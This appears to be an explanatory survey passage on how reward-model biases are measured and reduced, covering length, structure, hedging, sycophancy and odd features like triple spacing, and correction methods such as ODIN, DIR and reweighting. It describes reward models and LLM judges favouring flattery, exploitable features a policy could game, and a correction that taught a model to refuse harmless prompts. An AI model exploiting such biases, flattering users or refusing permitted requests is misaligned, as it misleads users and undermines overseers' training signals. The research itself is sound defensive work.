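When a feature is hard to edit, the practical choice is to correlate it with the reward model's score. Fein and colleagues did this to test whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each answer, they computed the log-probability per byte under one language model and subtracted the median log-probability per byte under nine others. A high value means the text is unusually typical of that one model. They then correlated this value with the score over 4,800 answers written by 24 language models. The average size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending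 on the reward model, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Squaring these figures gives about 1% of the variation in score ranks on average, and 4% to 16% for the individual cases. However, the correlations pool answers to different prompts, and they would be positive even for a perfect reward model if a language model's style resembled that of the better answers.

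Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, look inside the reward model because a single ranking accuracy does not measure each quality of a response separately. They train a small classifier to predict labels such as "succinct" or "verbose" from the vector that the last layer converts into a score. For most of the reward models they tested, the classifier was right 72% to 82% of the time, so the vector contains information about verbosity. This is not evidence that the score relies on verbosity, because the score is the vector multiplied by a fixed set of weights, and those weights may be close to zero in the direction that encodes verbosity.

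### Pairs that differ in one feature

To find out what a feature does to the score, the evaluator can change it and leave everything else alone. This produces a counterfactual pair: two answers to one prompt, one with the feature and one without. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define bias strength as the average difference in score over such pairs,

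$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{with}}) - r(x,y_{\text{without}})\big].$$

The prompt's constant cancels, as does the quality of the content if the edit did not change it. The method also works for features that are too rare for a regression. For example, none of the answers Wang and colleagues sampled had triple spaces between words, but a rewriter can easily add them.

Bias strength is measured in the units of each reward model's scores, and models don't share a common scale. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between good and bad answers of 2.8 points for the AllenAI model and 10.7 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, so a one-point bias matters more in the AllenAI model. The share of pairs in which the altered answer scores higher can be compared between models, but a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 5.

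In practice a language model makes the edits, and it may correct a typo or smooth a sentence while it adds the feature. A protocol called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) corrects for this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite adds the feature, the second removes it, and the evaluator compares the two rewrites. If the feature adds $\tau$ to the score and the rewriter's polish adds $e$, the first rewrite scores $\tau + e$ higher than the original but $(\tau + e) - e = \tau$ higher than the second rewrite. This works only if the polish adds the same amount to both rewrites' scores. It also doesn't remove the effect of changes that come with the feature itself, such as the extra content in a longer answer.

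*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE, and its printed examples show how hard it is to change only one feature. The longer version of a sentence about exercise adds advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, so it also has more information and technical vocabulary. The vagueness example turns prose into a series of labelled headings. The reward models in the study favoured the more structured answer in 89.5% of the pairs that tested structure, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

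Wang and colleagues checked for such side effects with three rewriters from different companies. When two of them edited the same answer, the score differences correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53. The measured bias strength for long, multi-sentence bullets in suggestions for TikTok videos was 6.4 with edits by GPT-5-mini, 1.0 with Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.3 with Claude Haiku 4.5. If the study had used only GPT-5-mini, this would have been the strongest bias it found. A language model that graded samples of the edits had given the vast majority 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing unnecessary, so such grades don't guarantee that the edits changed only the intended feature.

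The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of rewriter. Wang and colleagues studied the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. On a broad mix of 512 prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that raised its scores. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists raised them strongly as well. The effect of triple spaces ranged from +2.4 on prompts about conspiracy theories to −3.7 on requests to draft a workplace email. The average over all 20 topics was about 0.07, so an evaluator who pooled them would have found almost no effect.

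### Comparing the reward model with people

A reward model that favours lists may be right to do so, since people may find lists easier to read. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore showed the same counterfactual pairs to people. They studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's framing) and vagueness. For each feature they made 100 pairs with GPT-4o and collected three human judgements per pair. Write $m_i = 1$ if the reward model scores the altered answer in pair $i$ higher, and $h_i = 1$ if most annotators preferred it, with 0 otherwise. Their two measures are

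$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the altered answer, and ideally it equals the share in which people favour that answer. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree.

The team tested four reward models trained on the same public Skywork dataset. On average, skew was over 60% and miscalibration was 39.4%. The two measures can differ widely for a single feature. Structure had the highest skew but the lowest miscalibration, 12.6%, because people preferred the structured answers about as often as the reward models did. With sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable answer somewhat less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs because they and the annotators chose it on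 different pairs. For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration was above 50%, which is worse than choosing at random.

The human majority is a weak standard for some of these features. The paper gives an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a 2-to-1 vote as two thirds. The rate for length was 71.9%, so the three annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs. Another careful annotator would disagree with such a majority fairly often, so zero miscalibration is not a realistic target for length. Annotators were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs for vagueness, but they were the paper's authors and knew what the study was testing.

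Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two answers with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, people slightly preferred the answer with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model preferred the answer with more of it (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of this reliance on surface features in 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the edited pairs, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in their training data. They also suggest that annotators may notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers,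 which would make the edited pairs a harsher test than ordinary data.

General-purpose language models used as judges were also biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. An evaluator who replaced human annotators with such a judge would therefore treat a lot of sycophancy as acceptable.

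### Rewrites that keep the meaning

An evaluator can paraphrase two answers and check whether the same one still scores higher, as it should if their meaning hasn't changed. This test doesn't require choosing a feature in advance, but a change in ranking doesn't show which feature caused it. reWordBench, a 2025 benchmark, applies the idea systematically. It transforms pairs from an older test set, RewardBench, in ways that preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking, and compares accuracy before and after.

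A change in accuracy understates how unstable the scores are. If rewording turns 12% of pairs from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 10 points, but 14% of the rankings reverse.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for the most damaging paraphrases. Its method finds the tokens in an answer to which the score is most sensitive and has GPT-4o make small edits there, such as substituting a synonym. It repeats this on the edited text until the reward model's ranking reverses. A reversal proves that a damaging paraphrase exists, but it gives little information about how often an ordinary paraphrase would reverse the ranking, which developers need to know to judge the noise in normal training.

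The paraphrases can also change the tone. In one printed example, a user says that they feel better when they drink a lot. The better answer begins by saying that alcohol seems to be a way of calming down, and recommends breathing exercises. Its paraphrase gives the same advice but opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". A reader might reasonably like the paraphrase less, in which case part of the drop in score is justified.

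### Setting style against correctness

Other benchmarks test whether style can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. RM-Bench, from 2024, pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and presents each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The two answers have the same style in three comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong answer does in three. The last three are hard for a reward model that favors elaborate style.

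Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 0.8 for each step up in style. It ranks eight of the nine comparisons correctly, because one step of style is not enough to outweigh correctness. It fails only when a concise correct answer is compared with a formatted wrong one, which is two steps higher in style, so the gap is $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$. Its overall accuracy is 89%, and only a breakdown by style shows that it gets this comparison wrong every time.

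RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, doesn't cross styles in this way. In most of its categories, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the DeBERTa model scored 26.4%. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the public ranking at the time, scored 89.4% but still had most of the biases described below.

To test for reliance on length, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempted each problem 100 times. For each problem, the team selected one correct answer (171 words on average) and one wrong answer (184 words) from these attempts. They then had the same model expand the correct answer with more explanation and context, to 477 words on average. For each reward model, they recorded how often the original correct answer outscored the wrong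 one, and how often the expanded version did. The two rates would be equal if length had no influence. The first two columns of figures below show these rates, and the others show results from tests of hedging and agreement.

| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
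| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. It ranked short correct answers no better than chance, and it preferred long correct answers mainly because of their length. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, tend to prefer short answers. The AllenAI model loses 25 points of accuracy when the correct answer is verbose. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias, so that a model ranks a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

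These four models' scores also correlated positively with length on RewardBench 2, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. The results are compatible, because longer answers in that test set may be better, and padding a finished solution to a mathematics problem differs from giving a fuller answer to an open question. But an evaluator who had only the correlations would have concluded that all five models favour length.

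Without long wrong answers, the design cannot show whether a reward model does worse on the long versions because it penalises length or because it has more trouble recognising a correct solution in 477 words than in 171. That difficulty alone would move accuracy towards 50%, so the AllenAI model's 56.2% fits either explanation. However, subtracting a single direction associated with verbosity from that model's internal state (a correction covered in a later section) raised its accuracy to 75.5%, which favours a length penalty.

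### Hedging, agreement and position

To test the effect of hedging, Fein and colleagues used four sets of multiple-choice questions and changed only the opening of the answer. One version stated the answer directly, and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank the direct correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, the hedged wrong one, and the direct wrong one.

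Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer contained the hedge and the wrong one did not. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored hedged wrong answers higher 62.6% of the time.

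A preference for directness can be harmful when a reward model fails to recognise the correct answer, and Skywork-Llama-8B shows the preference in those cases too. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 99.7% of the cases it had ranked correctly without hedges, and in 98.6% of those it had ranked incorrectly. The test uses one stock hedging phrase, so its results may not carry over to an answer that explains which part is uncertain and why.

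In a related test, the team added the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and noted which label the reward model scored highest. They correlated that label with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Skywork-Qwen models, and zero for DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B had the best-calibrated labels but also the second-largest hedging penalty, so combining the two tests into a single "overconfidence" score would obscure a real difference between them.

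Measuring a reward model's preference for agreement requires changing the prompt, because an answer can only agree with something the user has said. The team added a suggested answer to each question and checked whether the reward model scored that answer highest. Comparing an answer's score with and without the suggestion would not have worked, because the scores for each prompt include a different arbitrary constant. The team kept only the questions that the reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion, so any agreement with a wrong user was a mistake caused by the user's message.

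In the table, the rate of agreement with wrong users ranged from 0.24 to 0.63. With right users, it should have been 1 and ranged from 0.60 to almost 1. Both rates are needed to judge a model. The AllenAI model had the best result with right users but the second-worst with wrong ones, as one would expect from a model that rewards agreement in general. DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right and wrong users, so the user's suggestion mostly disrupted its ranking. The rates also varied with the questions. The AllenAI model agreed with wrong users on 76% of the mathematics questions and 27% of those in PlausibleQA.

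The position of the correct option should not matter either. Fein and colleagues placed it at A, B, C and D in turn, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on the mathematics questions. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed between correct-first and correct-last orderings by 24.3 points on the mathematics questions and 1.8 points on MMLU. DeBERTa favoured the last option and the newer models favoured the first. These tests cover questions with a known answer, so they do not show how large the same biases are for advice or creative writing.

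### Searching for biases nobody listed

Counterfactual tests need someone to name the feature, and people tend to name the ones they already suspect. Wang and colleagues automated this step. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and belief in conspiracy theories, and used language models to generate prompts for each. Six open language models supplied answers, and Skywork-Llama-8B scored them. The search then had four steps:

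1. A language model receives several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. A rewriter adds each feature to other answers. The team measures the bias strength, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The search keeps the features that combine a high bias strength with a low win rate from the judge.
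4. A language model proposes four variations of each surviving feature, and the search returns to step 2.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's score on average but the judge prefers answers with it less than half the time. Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, remained after five rounds, a stricter check with all three rewriters, and a manual review. The team then tested these on new prompts and required the effect to be significant with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten met this requirement for both the reward model and the judge.

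| Feature added to the answer | Topic | Bias strength across rewriters | Judge's win rate for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.0 to 1.3 | 2% |
| An unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | 1.1 to 1.3 | 8% to 18% |
| A claim to learn continuously | The model's own consciousness | 0.6 to 1.0 | 11% to 12% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.5 to 3.2 | 17% to 26% |
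| Common mistakes that lead to discovery | Unethical behaviour | 0.1 to 1.9 | 21% to 57% |

The search found the reward model's preference for triple spaces only after varying its earlier proposals. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the first proposal was spelling errors, which the reward model penalised (−0.40). The second was repeated words, which it penalised more (−0.76). The third was extra spacing, which raised the score by 0.91. More rounds of variation also worked better than more initial proposals in a comparison of search settings, but the team ran each setting only once.

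The unsourced quotations suggested a broader problem, so Wang and colleagues wrote a more general feature by hand: specific but false details about the made-up event. This feature had a bias strength of 2.5 and a judge's win rate of 16%. The wording that a search returns may therefore describe only one instance of a wider bias.

The list of ten warrants some caution. GPT-5-mini was the only rewriter in the search rounds, and it also produced the largest effect for 12 of the 17 final candidates, where about 6 would be expected by chance. The search therefore probably selected some features because of how GPT-5-mini writes them. Many of the printed originals are also one-line refusals such as "I can't help with that". Adding any relevant sentence makes such an answer much longer and less abrupt, and the reward model may be responding to that. This could explain the high score for the advice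 on mental health, which some people would consider a reasonable addition. The judge is used as a substitute for human opinion, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that a judge can differ from people a good deal.

A search can also miss biases. To estimate how many, Wang and colleagues added artificial bonuses for three known features and checked whether the first step would propose them. It often did, even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. But it could propose a feature only if some of the sampled answers had it and others didn't. The team also notes that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because its answers are so unlikely to contain the features involved. Triple spacing is a likely example. Language models already write unsourced quotations, so training could reinforce those more easily.

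*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B had scored, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and identified six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. *Interpreting Preference Models w Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, looked for spurious features inside a reward model, using a tool that splits the model's internal state into many components. The post is pessimistic about finding unknown biases with its implementation, which had not found all the features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues' early attempts with the same tool were less productive than their search over answers, but they still consider the approach viable.

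## Removing a named feature during training

When an evaluator finds that a reward model relies on a feature it should ignore, the developers can retrain the model to discourage this. They can add a penalty to the loss, change the part of the network that produces the score, or change the comparisons the model learns from. Each approach requires someone to choose the feature first, and researchers have mostly tested the retrained models for reliance on that same feature.

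### Two scoring heads

Early corrections dealt with length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder, mixed up with what annotators really want, and has a separate model learn it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the separation inside a single reward model. Its last layer has two scoring heads where an ordinary reward model has one. One head gives a quality score $r^Q$, the other gives a length score $r^L$, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses their sum:

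$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_c)+r^L(x,y_c)-r^Q(x,y_r)-r^L(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss does not determine which head learns what. A second term does, with $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers and $T$ for the number of tokens in an answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, T)\big| - \rho(r^L, T).$$

It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with it. A third term, $\mathcal{L}_O = |W_Q W_L^\top|$, is zero when the two heads' weight vectors are perpendicular. Setting $W_Q$ to zero would help to satisfy both extra terms while leaving no quality score at all, so the team normalises the weights. The full loss is

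$$\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}_L(y_c)+\mathcal{L}_L(y_r)\big] + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_O,$$

with both coefficients set to 1. After training, the developers discard the length head and use $r^Q$ alone to train the policy.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. It rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one, but the corrected model still got more than half of those pairs wrong.

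Some of that remaining gap may reflect real quality that comes with length. But the penalty can also miss a length bias, because it compares answers to different prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words, those to another have 300 and 400, and people chose the longer answer both times. A quality head that gives the shorter answer 1 and the longer answer 2 on each prompt is adding a full point for length. Yet both chosen answers score 2 and both rejected answers score 1, so the score does not vary with length within either group and the penalty has no effect.

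Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers had the same average length, above 210 tokens. Those trained with ODIN won more often when GPT-4 was the judge, and eight students who rated answers to 60 prompts per comparison also preferred the ODIN policies. Scores on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. The team targeted and measured only one spurious feature, length, and left other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

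### Penalising information about the feature

A Pearson correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If a score rises with length up to 200 words and falls after that, the correlation can be zero even though the score depends heavily on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* similarly objects that some earlier corrections never describe the form of the bias.

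Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replaced the correlation with mutual information. For two variables $A$ and $B$ it is

$$I(A;B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right],$$

which is zero only if they are independent. Their method is called DIR. Let $z$ be the reward model's prediction of which answer in a pair people prefer, and $b$ a label for the bias attribute, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. The objective is

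$$\max\; I(z;\,x,y_c,y_r) - \lambda\, I(z;\,b).$$

The first term favors predictions that depend on the prompt and the answers, and the second penalizes any information the prediction carries about the attribute. Neither term can be computed exactly for a large network, so the method replaces each with a bound.

The first term is at least the average log-probability that the reward model assigns to the annotators' choices, plus a constant. Maximising this lower bound is the same as minimising the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

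The second term needs an upper bound. The reward model computes its prediction from the internal states of the two answers, so the prediction cannot contain more information about $b$ than those states do. Li and colleagues therefore limit the information in the states. They train a small classifier $q$ to guess $b$ from $h$, the difference between the two answers' states. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimate is

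$$\hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i\Big[\log q(b_i|h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j|h_i)\Big].$$

The first part measures how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label. The second measures how well the same prediction fits labels taken from the whole batch. Suppose half the pairs have each label, and the classifier is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The two parts average −0.33 and −1.20, so the estimate is 0.88, well above the true information of 0.37. If the classifier always gives each label a probability of one half, both parts are −0.69 and the estimate is zero.

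The estimate is a reliable upper bound only while the classifier is accurate. Each training step therefore updates the classifier first, then updates the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss plus $\lambda\hat I$. (The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the estimate, which would reward the model for keeping the information, but the text makes clear that the method should reduce it.)

This penalty is broader than necessary. It applies even when a state encodes length but the score does not depend on it. It also discourages encoding anything else that helps predict which answer is longer, including how much of the question the answer covers. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls how strong these side effects are.

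#### Length

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the public Skywork comparisons. On RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest correlation among the methods they compared, but far from the elimination claimed in the paper's title. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate.

A policy trained against the corrected model wrote 679 tokens on average, compared with 754 for the baseline. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. About three quarters of that gain came from a single trivia test, and accuracy on the reading test RACE fell by 4.5 points.

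On RM-Bench, raising the penalty strength $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% on comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and from 73.6% to 71.3% where the styles match. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped significantly. The stronger penalty made the model less dependent on style but no better at judging two answers in the same style. Li and colleagues measured no spurious feature other than length in this experiment.

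#### Bold text and lists

For formatting, the team added two small sets of misleading comparisons to an initial 71,600. In 0.7% of the training pairs, an answer with bold text beat the same answer without it. In another 1.4%, an answer formatted as a list beat the same answer without a list. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version, where 50% is neutral, and its average accuracy over four parts of a filtered RewardBench.

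| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers list | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Bradley–Terry without the biased pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Correlation penalty | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% |

About 2% of the data was enough to give the plain model a strong preference for formatting, and all three corrections brought that preference close to neutral. DIR had the highest average accuracy, although it scored 93.0% on one part of RewardBench, where the plain model scored 98.3%. The corrections targeted both bold and lists, and the experiment did not measure length, tone or any other spurious feature that they did not target.

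#### A flattering phrase, alone and together with length

Li and colleagues created a sycophancy bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training answers. In one setting, 40% of the data contained the phrase, and it was on the chosen answer 70% of the time. They tested each reward model on clean pairs, then on the same pairs with the phrase added to every rejected answer. With the phrase added, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.6% for the plain model and rose from 87.4% to 88.6% for DIR.

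A model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy on both tests. In another setting, where the phrase was on the chosen answer only 30% of the time, adding it to the rejected answers raised DIR's accuracy from 87.4% to 93.9%. The model had evidently learned to treat the phrase as a sign of a bad answer, which is still reliance on the phrase, although Li and colleagues count higher accuracy on this test as robustness. The plain model relied on the phrase less, with its accuracy rising from 86.0% to 88.9%.

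The team also penalised length and the phrase at the same time, with a separate classifier for each. These are the results with the phrase in 40% of the data, mostly on chosen answers:

| Penalty | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy with the phrase on rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 82.6% |
| Length only | 0.424 | not reported |
| Phrase only | not reported | 88.6% |
| Both | 0.445 | 84.4% |

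Penalising both features improved both results over the plain model, but each result improved less than when its feature was the only one penalised. The same happened when the phrase was in 80% of the data. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was highest with both penalties, at 70.0%, compared with 68.4% with the length penalty alone and 67.3% with neither.

The empty cells are the off-target measurements. They would show whether penalising length makes a reward model reward flattery more or less, and whether penalising the phrase changes its reliance on length. The team had already trained both models needed for these measurements.

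### Why deleting biased examples costs accuracy

In the formatting experiment, deleting the misleading pairs removed the bias as effectively as the penalty did, but accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points across all four parts of RewardBench. Li and colleagues conclude that deletion weakens the reward model's ability to learn robust signals.

It is unclear why accuracy fell in this case. The responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the pairs contained no information about content, and there were few of them. Perhaps the plain model's bias toward formatting raises its RewardBench score because the better answers there are more heavily formatted, but DIR was just as neutral about formatting and did not lose accuracy overall. The filter may also have removed ordinary pairs in which the winner happened to have more formatting, or the difference may be partly chance, since the paper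 gives only one figure per method.

Suppose the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons in a natural dataset. Deleting all 600 would leave only comparisons that the shorter answer wins, and the reward model would learn the reverse bias. Deleting 200 of them would make length uninformative on average, but would discard a fifth of the data. Those 200 pairs also contained information about accuracy, relevance and completeness. Because longer answers tend to be more complete, deleting them would also make completeness a weaker predictor of the annotators' choices.

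Chen and colleagues describe earlier attempts to correct length bias by changing the training data, including balancing it by length. These attempts either lowered the reward model's accuracy or left its scores substantially correlated with length. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, a 2025 paper, attributes the lost accuracy to ignoring the legitimate influence of length. Its method adjusts that influence for each query, because people want long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

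### Reweighting by susceptibilities

Developers can also keep every pair and change how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) calculated these weights from measurements of the reward model. They aimed to change the losses on RM-Bench by a chosen amount, rather than specifying a feature directly. RM-Bench comparisons are Easy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, Normal when the styles match, and Hard when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that relies on style has a low loss on Easy comparisons and a high loss on Hard ones.

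#### From training pairs to test losses

The team first trained an ordinary reward model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on 74,508 Skywork pairs. Call its parameters $w^*$. They then sampled other parameter settings $w$ near $w^*$, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\kappa\sum_j \ell_j(w) - \frac{g}{2}\,\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on training pair $j$. The first term favours settings that fit the training data, and the second keeps them close to $w^*$. The sampling procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. The team ran it in four chains and took 100 draws from each.

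For every sampled setting, they recorded the loss on each training pair and the losses $\phi_i$ on the three RM-Bench groups. These records are enough to predict the effect of reweighting. Multiplying pair $j$'s loss by a weight $\rho_j$ changes the exponent above by $-\kappa(\rho_j-1)\ell_j$. Differentiating the average of $\phi_i$ over the sampled settings, at $\rho_j=1$, gives

$$\frac{\partial\langle\phi_i\rangle}{\partial\rho_j} = -\kappa\big(\langle\phi_i\ell_j\rangle - \langle\phi_i\rangle\langle\ell_j\rangle\big) = -\kappa\,\text{Cov}(\phi_i,\ell_j).$$

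If the settings with a low loss on pair $j$ also tend to have a low loss on Hard, the covariance is positive, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The susceptibility is $\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}(\phi_i,\,\ell_j-\bar\ell)$. Subtracting the average training loss $\bar\ell$ accounts for the weight that the other pairs lose when one pair gains it.

#### From a target to one weight per pair

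The susceptibilities form a matrix with 3 rows and 74,508 columns. The developers choose a target change $t$ in the three losses and look for weight changes $s$ with $\chi s = t$. Three equations in 74,508 unknowns have infinitely many solutions. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

$$s = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}t, \qquad \rho_j = 1 + \alpha s_j,$$

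where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The main target was $t=(2,-1,-2)$, which raises the Easy loss and lowers the other two.

Ignoring the correction for correlations between the three losses, a pair's score is the dot product of its column of susceptibilities with the target. A pair with susceptibilities (0.1, 0, −0.2) scores $0.2+0+0.4=0.6$, so it gains weight. A pair with (−0.2, −0.1, 0.1) scores $-0.4+0.1-0.2=-0.5$, so it loses weight.

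With $\alpha=250$, 5.3% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, Wang, Donoway and Murfet swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. This is only a rough substitute for a negative weight, because it multiplies the intended gradient by $e^f$, where $f$ is the original chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. When the original chosen answer leads by 2, the gradient is about 7.4 times too strong. The changes to the weights were also too large for the linear approximation to guarantee the result, and the team describes the method's success as an empirical finding.

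#### What retraining changed

They retrained the reward model from the same starting point with the new weights. They also tried a finer target with fifteen losses, one for each difficulty group in each of five kinds of prompt. The figures are average accuracies over five runs.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
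| Three-loss target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The three-loss target raised Hard by 14.2 points and lowered Easy by 14.0. The gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17, so the reward model relied much less on style, but it was no better at picking the correct answer when the styles matched. The effect was largest on chat prompts, where Hard rose by 36 points, and close to zero on code.

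The weights acted mainly on length, although RM-Bench also varies Markdown. Pairs with a longer chosen answer tended to lose weight, with a correlation of −0.23. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the weights had almost no correlation with lists, headers or numbering. Weights based on length alone did much worse. In a single run, they reversed the bias, raising the Hard score to 72.0% and lowering the Easy score to 46.3%. They also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. That comparison used one untuned setting, so a gentler length weighting might do better.

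The most informative result was a failure on RM-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is to answer, but accuracy on their Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team suspected that the cause was training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal, and found 2,112 pairs where the chosen answer was at least twice as long as a rejected refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. The length correction was in effect training the reward model to prefer refusals.

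To check this, the team reset those 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained. The drop was 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on Hard was still 14.6 points. This is direct evidence that training pairs with a strong length cue can also teach something the developers want to keep, which would have been lost if they had deleted the pairs.

The fifteen-loss target also largely avoided the problem. Accuracy on the same Easy comparisons fell by only 1.7 points, because this target included a separate loss for them. But the drop on RewardBench 2, which was not part of the target, grew from 1.4 points to 4.3.

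Neither benchmark was held out, because RM-Bench defined the target and the team consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing between targets. They measured overall accuracy and the effect on refusals, but not how much the reward model relied on features they had not targeted, such as flattery or expressed confidence.

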